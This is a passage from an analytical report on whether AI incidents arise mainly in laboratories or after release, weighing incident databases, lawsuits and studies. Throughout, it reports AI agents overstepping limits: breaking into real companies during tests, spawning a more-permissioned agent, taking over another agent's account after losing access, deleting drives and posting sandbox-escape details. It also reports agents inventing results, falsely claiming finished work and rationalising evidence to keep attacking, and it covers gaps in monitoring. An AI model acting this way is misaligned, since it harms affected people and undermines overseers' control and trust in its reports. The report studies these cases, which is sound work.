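The other two labels give less support to the view that users are to blame. The model labeled a human as the main cause of only 281 incidents and an AI system as the main cause of 699. These numbers are hard to interpret because "AI" covers systems that generate harmful content, even at someone's request, and "human" includes both developers and users. Of the 416 incidents labeled intentional, at least 127 must have an AI system as their main cause, even if every incident with a human or "other" cause was intentional. In some of these, a person probably used a generator to deceive someone and the model labeled the generator as the cause.

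The trend over time is better evidence about users, because deliberate misuse has become a much larger part of the record. The share of incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share with a human cause. An earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in this category, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. The tracker's developers warn that the underlying reports are voluntary and that its patterns are only indicative.

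### Why "pre-deployment" doesn't mean "in a developer's laboratory"

The 2% may leave out some incidents that happen inside AI companies, because a developer's internal use of a released model would probably be labelled "post-deployment". *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) mentions a possible example at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Kiro, an AI coding tool that AWS was using internally, reportedly decided to delete and recreate a software environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Full details are not public. If this account is right, the incident happened at the developer while the developer was operating the tool, even though Kiro was already a product.

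The pre-deployment label can also cover incidents that did not happen in a laboratory test. Its definition includes vulnerabilities caused by coding errors during development, which need not involve any accident during a test. The 22 pre-deployment incidents therefore leave out some laboratory incidents and include some incidents of other kinds.

Companies that run their own products for the public are a bigger complication. Waymo and Zoox, for example, build and operate driverless taxis. When one of their cars hits something, the system is in public use, so the incident is post-deployment. But the passenger isn't driving, and the developer, rather than a separate customer, sets up and operates the car. These incidents therefore support the claim that most incidents happen after release, but count against the claim that most come from users.

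### What the incidents are

The database's own roundups give a better idea of what people are reporting. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the editors added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Many of the examples below are allegations.

| Group | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | A fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice of the victim's daughter |
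| Political influence | 25 | Fake videos of politicians before an election in Kosovo |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | False citations in two extradition appeals by British prosecutors |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi that drove onto light-rail tracks |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 | Fake nude images of school students |
| Privacy, identity, reputation and other fake media | 12 | A false announcement of an actor's death |
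| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 11 | A chatbot that reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | An agent that tried to delete a user's emails despite orders to stop |
| Public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 | A wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | Secret scoring of job applicants |

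Only three of the 148 titles, again about 2%, clearly describe something that went wrong in a developer's tests or internal use. One is the attack on Hugging Face. In another, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted on public websites details of how to escape its sandbox during an evaluation. The third concerns an internal agent at Meta whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees. Atherton notes, however, that several events involving agents in late July came too late for this roundup.

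Developers account for a larger share if we count incidents by who was operating the system. Ten of the 18 incidents with physical systems involve Waymo or Zoox vehicles. Adding the three laboratory cases gives 13 incidents, or about 9% of the batch, in which a developer was running the system. The real figure is somewhat higher, because a few other incidents involve services that companies such as Meta and Google run themselves. Even so, someone other than the developer was operating the system in most of the 148 cases.

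The sizes of the groups in the table depend partly on what the editors searched for, so they don't show which harms are most common. Of the 25 political incidents, 14 are about Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake media around the election there and then searched back through the local news. The February to April roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) shows something similar for health scams, with separate records of fake videos of public figures in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, some from as early as 2023.

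The variety of the incidents is much harder to explain away. The scams, fake images, flawed court filings and crashes occurred in many countries and involved many products, and none depended on a poorly isolated test. Some were also very costly. In November, American prosecutors charged three men with using AI to imitate the voices and images of company executives and lawyers. The AI Incident Database lists alleged losses of about $129 million.

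Users also use released systems for hacking and covert influence. The summer roundup includes an extortion attempt in which an attacker used AI to help break into a victim's cloud account, and a ransomware operator that reportedly relied on a language model to attack a company's live database. Google alleged that a group used its Gemini model to make phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal people's details. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. In these cases a person chose the target and the goal, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

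The evidence about software vulnerabilities is much thinner. According to an October 22 entry in the OECD's monitor, AI systems discovered critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Finding a flaw doesn't harm anyone by itself, and it helps defenders if they can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. The discovery would support this section's view only if someone had used a released system to find or exploit such a flaw and had then attacked somebody. The OECD's entry is an automated summary of news reports, which is not enough to establish that.

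### Incidents that involve children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what failed in 1,331 public incidents in which AI plausibly harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of doing so. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents, AIAAIC, another public repository, supplied 141, and the AI Incident Database supplied 47. The study therefore doesn't simply repeat the tracker's result with the same data, although all three sources depend heavily on public reporting.

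Two members of the team read each incident and chose one main failure for it. Harm to children was most often associated with misuse, poor governance or the circumstances of deployment, while defects in the model itself were less prominent. Many of the children had never used the system that harmed them. In Almendralejo in Spain, for example, students used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes.

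This fits the view that incidents come from use, but the coding rule explains part of the result. When an incident had several causes, Jiao and colleagues recorded only the one closest to the harm. In Almendralejo, this was malicious use by the students. The researchers noted as a contributing failure that the app would make a nude image of any identifiable child, but they didn't count it. A rule like this tends to assign an incident to the last person who acted, who is usually a user.

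The rule doesn't always favour developers. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a failure of the system's reliability, although they think the incident was severe because the school's procedure had no human check before the armed response.

Jiao and colleagues also treat their findings about failures as provisional. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement about the main failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions. The study is decent evidence that safe answers in a laboratory test don't guarantee safety in a school or a family home, but weaker evidence about how to divide the blame between developers and everyone else.

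### Agents in ordinary use

The incidents so far mostly involve people who misuse AI or trust it too much. If agents went beyond their instructions only in cyber tests, there would still be a good case that this particular problem belongs to developers. *Scheming in the wild*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is the largest attempt to find out whether agents also do it for ordinary users. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or deployer wants. It also includes related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

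Their source was X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where users often post screenshots of strange things that an AI system has done. They searched for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that met three conditions. A post had to mention AI, it had to contain a word associated with scheming or with reactions such as shock, and it had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search produced 3,391,950 posts, which the researchers narrowed down in stages:

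1. A cheap language model removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, which left 183,420.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To get a 5, a post needed clear evidence of behaviour for which a mundane explanation was less plausible than a scheming-related one. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
3. The researchers grouped posts about the same event and left out experiments, which gave them 698 separate incidents.

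Users described agents that deleted files, invented results or reported finishing work they had not done. Anthropic's coding agent destroyed a service's entire online infrastructure, including 2.5 years of student submissions. Google's coding tool Antigravity misinterpreted a request to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.

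No incident scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used software library. An agent submitted code to the project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, none of which explicitly called for anything like this.

Some of the other cases look like small versions of what happened in the developers' tests. A Gemini agent that was only allowed to make plans reportedly started another agent that had permission to change files. After an operator removed an agent's access to the chat service Discord, it took over another agent's account and kept posting. No one had asked these agents to hack anything, and their users had posted about them months before the attack on Hugging Face. These cases make it less likely that unauthorised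 workarounds occur only in cyber tests with the safeguards switched off.

The researchers did not independently confirm most of the 698 cases, and 516 of them had the lowest score that counted. They told Claude to give lower scores to jokes, promotional posts and implausible claims, and they looked more closely at the highest-scoring incidents and at examples of particular behaviours. They also checked Claude's scores against those of two human experts on 52 posts. Claude's agreement with the experts' joint view was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, so Claude seems to score posts about as well as an expert does. But neither Claude nor the experts could usually tell whether a screenshot was genuine or what the user had typed before it.

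There is also some doubt about whether these agents were scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstandings or limited ability could explain the most harmful cases, such as the deleted databases. That doubt is a serious problem for a study of scheming, but it matters less for where incidents come from. Whether Antigravity misunderstood its user or ignored him, he lost his photographs to a released product running on his own computer.

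Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. Agents may have started behaving worse, but many more people were also using them, and several new agent products came out in those months. We can't work out how often agents misbehaved without knowing how many tasks they carried out. X has an unusually large number of software developers among its users, which probably explains why the sample has so many coding agents.

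Because the study was designed to exclude experiments, all 698 incidents come from real use. They show that such incidents happen outside laboratories, in larger numbers than the AI Incident Database would suggest, but not that they outnumber incidents inside laboratories. Many of the 698 also did little or no harm, so the OECD would probably class some as hazards and leave others out entirely.

### When the developer's design is part of the cause

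The evidence that most incidents happen after release is strong, but it doesn't rule out developers as the cause, since their decisions can lead to incidents while customers are using a system. Lawsuits and other allegations about chatbots and self-harm are probably the best test of this objection, because the user typed the messages but the developer decided how the chatbot would respond.

In November, Reuters reported that the parents of an American girl identified as Emma had sued Google. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database, she began using Gemini at 13 on a school laptop. Her parents allege that she made a plan to end her life in conversations with the chatbot, and that it helped her hide her feelings from her family. They say they found out after the school's software flagged a document. They accuse Google of pushing its AI products on students and failing to warn of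 the dangers.

This incident happened at a school and in a home. The school was the deployer, since it issued the laptop, and Emma was the user. But on the question of cause, the parents argue that Google should have designed, promoted or explained its product differently. If they are right, filing the incident only under "users" would be misleading.

Jiao and colleagues reached a similar judgement about an earlier case, in which a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months in an emotional relationship with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with distinct personalities. They identified the main failure as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, even though their coding rule looks for the cause closest to the harm, which in other cases led them to the user. They also note that the service did not direct the teenager to crisis help and made emotionally intimate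 conversation available to a minor. In their view, the relationship as a whole could end in harm without any single message being dangerous. A safety test that examines one answer at a time could therefore miss the problem.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite a lawsuit, also reported by Reuters, that links a murder-suicide to an OpenAI chatbot that allegedly confirmed a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs. The summer roundup includes a claim that OpenAI failed to intervene in conversations before a woman's suicide in Montreal, and another that ChatGPT discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking medical care before he developed a blood clot in his lung. The Montreal complaint is mainly about the developer's inaction, whereas the Florida complaint is about allegedly harmful advice from the chatbot itself.

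There are good reasons not to accept these claims automatically. A lawsuit gives one side's account, and families have a legal reason to emphasise what the company did. Someone in a crisis might have come to harm without a chatbot, and a determined user sometimes gets around a safeguard. Developers also have an interest in describing a harmful conversation as misuse. To decide between the families' and developers' accounts, we would need the full conversations and evidence about what a better design would have changed, such as whether users in similar distress sought help more often when the chatbot stopped the conversation and gave them a crisis line number.

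Still, the objection seems right in principle, and it applies beyond chatbots. A lawyer who files a brief citing cases that a model made up should have checked them, but the model's error also contributed. Crashes of Waymo and Zoox vehicles often involve no user who could be blamed. Of the 148 incidents in the summer roundup, 11 involved chatbots, 19 involved errors in formal records and 18 involved physical systems. If a developer's design contributed to all of these, the total would be 48, or about a third. This is only a rough illustration, because some of the 48 surely had other causes, and the design of image generators may have contributed to incidents in other groups.

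The objection is weaker for fraud, since a tool that works as designed can still help a criminal. Developers of voice cloners could check users' identities or refuse to copy a voice without consent, but the criminal's decision explains much more of the harm than any defect in the product does.

If the objection succeeds, some of the responsibility shifts from users to developers, but the incidents still happened outside the laboratory. Changes to the released products might have helped Emma, the Character.AI user or the man who lost his photographs, but better-sealed test environments would not have.

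## The view that the records cannot answer the question: how complete public databases are

Emma's parents learned about her conversations with Gemini because her school's software flagged a document, and the public learned about them because her parents sued Google. Without the software or the lawsuit, no database would include the case. Nearly all the evidence on both sides depends on somebody noticing an event, realising that an AI system played a part in it and publishing an account.

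People who run or study incident databases warn against drawing conclusions from the total number of incidents recorded. Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat incident counts as a noisy signal, much as health agencies treat case numbers during an epidemic. Both papers are mainly about whether AI is becoming more dangerous, but their warning applies at least as much to where incidents come from, because a fair comparison of two sources needs a database that misses a similar share of incidents from each.

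Abraham and colleagues give an example of how quickly a database's records can be reported as a research finding. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog stated that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) was now a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Sean McGregor, the database's founder, co-wrote the paper that warns about this episode, but his *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Guardian's use of the analysis among the database's achievements.

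McGregor is also a co-author of Mengesha's paper, so the two papers are not independent. Both come from people who know the data unusually well but also want companies and governments to report more, which gives them some reason to stress the gaps. It is therefore worth looking at how the databases work.

### How three databases find, merge and date incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports. By the spring of 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to look for reports in other languages. Human editors decide what to admit and group reports about the same incident under one title. Sometimes they put several related events under one title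 because the press covered them as one story.

The OECD's monitor automatically takes groups of articles about the same event from a news intelligence platform, and language models sort them. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper returns to an event two weeks later, the monitor may list the event twice. Some of the articles it includes describe a general pattern rather than a particular event.

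These flaws can greatly inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns.

The third database is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). People select and edit its entries, as they do for the AI Incident Database. Its name suggests a wider scope that also includes algorithms, automation, and controversies.

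The three databases also date events differently. The AI Incident Database gives the date of the incident, AIAAIC often gives only a month or year, and the OECD's monitor uses the date of the news report. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had to reconcile these dates when they merged the three databases. Where they knew when the harm began, the date in the database was typically 117 days later. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was more than 485 days.

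### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six filters, all of which an incident has to pass. These filters can work quite differently from one another.

The first example is invented but resembles the break-ins of 2026. During a developer's training run, an agent finds a password someone left online, logs in to a small company's storage account and reads some files. The second example is based on one in Mengesha's paper. A lender in a country where few people speak English uses a credit-scoring model that gives unfairly low scores to people from certain postcodes.

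| Filter | What has to happen | Agent in a training run | Credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | The developer's monitoring must flag the run, or the small company must check its logs | Each applicant sees one refusal, and nobody sees the pattern |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | Easy for the developer, but the small company sees only a login with a valid password | Hard, since applicants may not know that a model scored them |
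| Recording | Someone makes a record that survives | The developer keeps the agent's logs | The lender keeps the scores but no record of any harm |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The developer decides | No applicant can afford to pursue it, and no journalist looks into it |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | Very likely | Unlikely if only a local newspaper covers it |
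| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Yes, because the agent entered another company's account | Yes, because people suffered discrimination |

A laboratory incident is most likely to go unrecorded because nobody detects it or the developer doesn't disclose it. Anthropic found its break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs, and OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI had disclosed only a minority of its losses of control by the time of the lawsuit. Once a developer publishes an account, the last two filters hardly ever exclude the incident, because journalists now cover such announcements widely. But the scope filter would probably still exclude an escape attempt that the developer had contained.

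The lender's incident drops out much earlier, because nobody realises there is anything to report or keep secret. In Mengesha's version, the lender eventually replaces the model and no one ever identifies the pattern.

Some deployers' incidents reach the databases easily. Atherton's summer roundup includes one from the chat service Discord, whose automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users in July over harmless images. People who lose their accounts know at once, can complain in public, and can find others with the same problem. The credit applicants have none of these advantages, though losing a loan may have hurt them more.

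McGregor explains that companies often stop incidents at the disclosure filter because of legal risk. Under American tort law, a person suing for damages has to establish a harm, and a company's own catalogue of harms could be used as evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and the parties to about two thousand other lawsuits were waiting for the result. Instead of cataloguing harms, many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. A company can therefore know a great deal about its failures without recording any of them as incidents.

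Deployers have the same legal worry as developers, so this filter keeps incidents of both kinds out of the databases. But whether laboratory incidents become public depends much more on a single decision. If one developer changes its policy, dozens of old incidents can become public in a week. No single decision would reveal all the unfair credit scores, because thousands of lenders hold the evidence and most of them haven't looked for it.

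### Fame, language and delay

Small differences at each filter can produce a large difference in what reaches the database. If half the incidents of one kind pass each filter, only one in 64 passes all six. If 90% of another kind pass each filter, slightly more than half reach the database. The second kind is then 34 times as likely to appear, although it is only 1.8 times as likely to pass any one filter. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

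According to Mengesha and colleagues, incidents probably have the best chance of being recorded when they are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly about AI, and when the victims speak English and have the means to make themselves heard. The paper's examples are a chatbot in the United States whose shocking answer goes viral and a fatal self-driving car crash. Bias cases that people pursue in court have a moderate chance, and slow, scattered harms to poor or remote communities have the worst.

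Laboratory break-ins are highly visible once a company has announced them, as are lawsuits against famous chatbots. The least visible incidents are mostly at deployers, where a model makes bad decisions about people who never learn that it exists. The bias towards visible incidents therefore doesn't simply favour the view that incidents come from released systems. The records probably undercount incidents at deployers too, perhaps by more than they undercount those at laboratories.

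Language has a similar effect. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. Probably no one has searched local news for most countries as Atherton did for Kosovo. Language barriers probably hide some laboratory incidents too. The developers in the best-documented break-ins of 2026 are all American, which is only weak evidence that Chinese developers' agents behaved better.

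Delays distort the picture for recent months in particular. Between May and July 2026, Atherton and the other editors added a wrongful arrest from June 2021 and an earthquake warning system's failure from February 2023. How long an incident takes to appear depends heavily on its type. Abraham and colleagues found that reports about deepfakes since 2021 had a median delay of one day, while reports about self-driving cars came out 170 days after the event on average. (An average is more sensitive than a median to a few very late reports, so the true contrast may be smaller.)

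Harms that come to light through lawsuits tend to appear late, because a family needs time to discover what happened, find a lawyer and file a complaint. For example, the summer roundup includes a lawsuit over a suicide in Montreal in July 2025. A count at the end of 2026 would include the break-ins that developers announced within weeks, but would still lack many of the year's incidents involving customers. For a year or two, laboratory incidents could look like a larger share of the total than they are.

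### A comparison with compulsory crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can check a news-based record against a more complete one. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report any collision within ten days. Companies face penalties if they don't comply, so these reports don't depend on press interest.

Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries about autonomous vehicles from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most four such incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The two series were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by two months to allow for reporting delays raised the correlation to only 0.20, which was not statistically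 significant.

The researchers also used a statistical method to look for lasting changes in level. They found five in the state's reports and three in the database, but only two matched. The database did not show the changes in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, which probably reflect the pandemic's effect on testing and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

The comparison has weaknesses. More than half of the months had no incident in the database, and with counts this low, chance alone can hide a real connection. A database that recorded one collision in ten at random would also have a very uneven monthly series. And the two records cover slightly different events, because the database includes some incidents outside California and some Teslas that had a human supervisor. The result is good evidence that the news misses most minor collisions, but weaker evidence that it would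 miss a large change over several years.

Abraham and colleagues think that experts can still learn a lot by reading the individual reports. From the database alone, they worked out when Waymo's cars first appeared on California's roads, when Cruise's expansion began and when Cruise stopped. Two of these dates matched important changes in the official data. But they already knew the industry's history and had seen that data, so a panel without this knowledge would be a fairer test.

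The companies that report the missing collisions are testing their own vehicles, so a developer was operating the system in each case. If the AI Incident Database added all these collisions, its share of incidents with a developer as the operator would rise considerably. Some might even count as pre-deployment incidents, although they happened on public streets.

### The largest merged list

Allmendinger and colleagues have probably assembled the fullest list so far. They merged all three databases as they stood in early September 2026 and got 9,001 incidents since January 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, and the other 6,129 from the OECD's monitor.

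The researchers merged the records in stages, first joining those that cited the same article or the same incident number from the AI Incident Database. They then used a language model to remove any remaining entries from the OECD's monitor that lacked an actual harm or a real role for AI. Next, they grouped records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and used a model to identify which of them described the same event. They treated later lawsuits, fines and investigations as part of the original incident.

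The researchers told the model to keep records separate when it was unsure, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident. That is sensible for their purpose, but it means 9,001 may be too high a count of separate recorded incidents. For example, a story that resurfaced a year later under a different headline could easily be counted twice.

Two Anthropic language models then labelled the incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all of them and had to support every label with a quotation from the record or a linked article. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder scored 0.92, which is close to perfect. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. Their labels agreed well on who had provided the system (0.86 to 0.92 over three runs) but less well on who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84). The comparison with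 the human coder is better evidence, because models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

Every incident on the list is labelled with its provider and its deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues used these labels to compare what companies disclose. Companies had warned investors beforehand about that type of risk in 58% of cases where they had only provided the system, 24% where they had only deployed it, and 38% where they had done both. This is some evidence that deployers write less about AI risks than developers do, but it doesn't show who causes more incidents.

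Two features of the data would make such a count hard to interpret anyway. Malicious use accounts for 3,828 of the incidents, and 1,706 of those have no organisation recorded as the system's provider or deployer. The coding rules also count a developer that tests its own unreleased model as both provider and deployer, and they count Meta the same way when its public support chatbot lets hackers take over Instagram accounts. The labels could help to show who was operating a system, but they couldn't separate laboratory tests from public services.

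The study mainly examined whether companies tell their investors about the harms their AI causes. Companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, at least one company involved had suitable filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, no company involved had mentioned the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. That difference fits McGregor's point about incentives, because companies wrote mostly about harms that could cost them money.

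Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). The overall disclosure rate could be higher, because this figure covers only securities filings, and a company can also publish a report on its website or notify another regulator. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which published most of the detailed laboratory disclosures of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet.

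### How overlap can show what is missing

We can estimate how many incidents went unrecorded from two incomplete lists if we know how many incidents the lists share. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate cases of a disease. The totals of 2,872 and 6,129 incidents don't show how much any two of the AI databases overlap, so the example here uses invented numbers.

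Suppose one list has 1,500 incidents, another has 2,000, and 500 are on both. The second list has therefore found 500 of the first list's 1,500, or one in three. If the first list is a fair sample of all incidents, the second list has probably found about one in three of those as well. Its 2,000 incidents would then be a third of the total, which makes the total 6,000:

total = (first list × second list) ÷ shared = (1,500 × 2,000) ÷ 500 = 6,000

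Together the lists contain 3,000 different incidents (1,500 plus 2,000, minus the 500 that appear on both). About half of all incidents would be on neither list.

The calculation works only if an incident's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases don't meet this condition, because they draw on much of the same news. Suppose there are 30,000 incidents but journalists write about only 6,000 of them. If both databases pick from those 6,000, we would expect the same overlap as in the example, and the method would again give 6,000. That would be a correct estimate of the number of newsworthy incidents, but it would leave out the other 24,000.

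Copying between databases lowers the estimate further. When Allmendinger's team merged databases, it looked for records in different databases with the same AI Incident Database number, which suggests that some copying happens. If the second list had copied 250 of the shared incidents from the first, it would have found only 1,750 by itself, 250 of them also on the first list. The estimate would then be 10,500 instead of 6,000.

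Other errors can make the estimate too high. If researchers fail to match 100 of the 500 incidents that appear in both databases, the estimate rises to 7,500. It would also be too high if the databases deliberately covered different countries, because they would then overlap less than chance predicts. But when databases draw on the same news, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is best to treat it as a rough minimum.

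For laboratory incidents, the method could be badly misleading. If a developer publishes 27 cases and two databases each record all of them, the overlap is complete and the formula gives a total of 27, even if the developer withheld another 53, as California's allegations about OpenAI would roughly imply. A useful second list would have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the developer's announcement, such as the companies whose systems the agents entered.

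### Lower bounds and trends

The databases' defenders reasonably reply that an incomplete record still sets a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the databases contain duplicates and allegations, but think so much harm goes unreported that the totals are still a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm.

A minimum is more useful the closer it is to the true number. Researchers studying chatbots and self-harm found that the AI Incident Database's records represented at most about 110,000 harmful conversations in 2025. They combined usage figures with OpenAI's data on how its models respond, and estimated that American users had about 4 million such conversations that year. The estimate is rough, mainly because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. If it is even approximately right,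 the records accounted for less than 3% of the total.

Minimum counts are much less help in showing where *most* incidents come from, because the ratio between two minimums can differ from the true ratio. The AI Incident Database's labelled set has 22 pre-deployment incidents and 958 post-deployment ones. For pre-deployment incidents to be the true majority, post-deployment incidents would have to be more than 43 times as likely to reach the database. The invented percentages for the six filters gave a factor of 34, so a factor above 43 is conceivable. But it seems unlikely, because the self-harm figures suggest that the databases also miss the great majority of some common harms from released products.

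An incomplete database can also show trends if its biases stay the same every year, because they largely cancel out when we compare one year with the next. Suppose a database always records a tenth of all incidents. A rise from 100 to 150 entries would then mean that actual incidents rose from about 1,000 to 1,500. The percentage increase would be right even though both recorded totals were far too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they classify trends, provided that the method of measurement stays the same.

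For laboratory incidents, that condition failed in 2026, when the shares of incidents detected and disclosed both rose within a few months. Developers started to look harder. Anthropic searched its old test runs, and OpenAI improved its monitors. Press reports and then a lawsuit made it harder to keep incidents private, and each new disclosure put pressure on other companies to check their own records.

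If developers had 60 incidents a year and published three of them in 2025 but 20 in 2026, the number of published incidents would rise almost sevenfold without any change in what their agents did. Agents did become more capable over the same period, so some of the actual increase in disclosures may well reflect more incidents, but we can't determine how much from the public record.

The same problem affects how recorded incidents divide between AI developers and everyone else. No comparable search took place among the lenders, schools and hospitals that use AI, so the developers' share of recorded incidents would have risen in 2026 even if their true share had stayed the same. Year-on-year comparisons could become more reliable once developers search their logs the same way each year and publish everything they find.

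## What developers can see that others cannot

Anthropic could search its old test runs because it had kept them. A lender or a hospital that uses an AI system usually keeps less detailed records and has less reason to read them. If developers report more break-ins by agents than deployers do, more may be going wrong in laboratories, or developers may be better able to notice what goes wrong and, since July, more willing to publish it. Few people dispute that the published cases happened. The disagreement about where incidents come from begins with which of these explanations accounts for more of them.

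### What each party can observe

A developer that tests an agent can record every command, every reply from a tool and the model's chain of thought. It also has the model, so it can repeat parts of a run. In a later study of the break-ins, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and checked whether they acted differently.

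The results led Anthropic to correct its first account, given in July, that Claude attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now considers that claim too strong. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model that had stopped by itself carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and pursued their task recklessly. The affected companies could not have learned any of this from their server logs.

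A developer sees much less of what its customers do. Requests to a cloud product pass through its computers, but privacy terms and deletion rules limit what it may keep and read. If a contract required it to delete a customer's logs after a month, for example, it could not search in July for something that happened in April. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that OpenAI excludes business data from training by default, so training, at least, leaves out data from many deployers. A developer also can't always trace material back to a person. When OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, the company said it could not notify those users.

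Developers check some ordinary conversations. OpenAI describes a method in which a model reads real interactions and looks for subtle signs in users' reactions that an answer failed them, even if they didn't realise it. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes another OpenAI system that takes ChatGPT conversations without names attached, removes the original reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then check the new reply for deception. OpenAI can use this to find problems with a model before release, but not to count incidents, because no customer received the new replies.

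Both methods suit chatbots better than agents. A developer may see an agent's command to delete a folder without knowing that the folder held the only copy of someone's photos.

By contrast, a deployer can see the damage but often not the cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. A business whose staff used the model might have noticed the change in its answers. Only OpenAI knew what it had changed in training, and even OpenAI could only hypothesize about which changes were responsible. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that both developers and deployers keep records of an agent's activity, design and tools, and share those records with investigators on request.

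The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no record of its use. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the guardrails on American models hindered the work. If Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, Z.ai could not have seen this work, nor could it see a criminal who ran the model the same way to attack someone.

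### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three breaches, according to press reports and its own post of July 30, but the count is now out of date. The company began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

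The search also missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for runs with internet access, and the agent overlooked the set of transcripts containing this break-in. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation.

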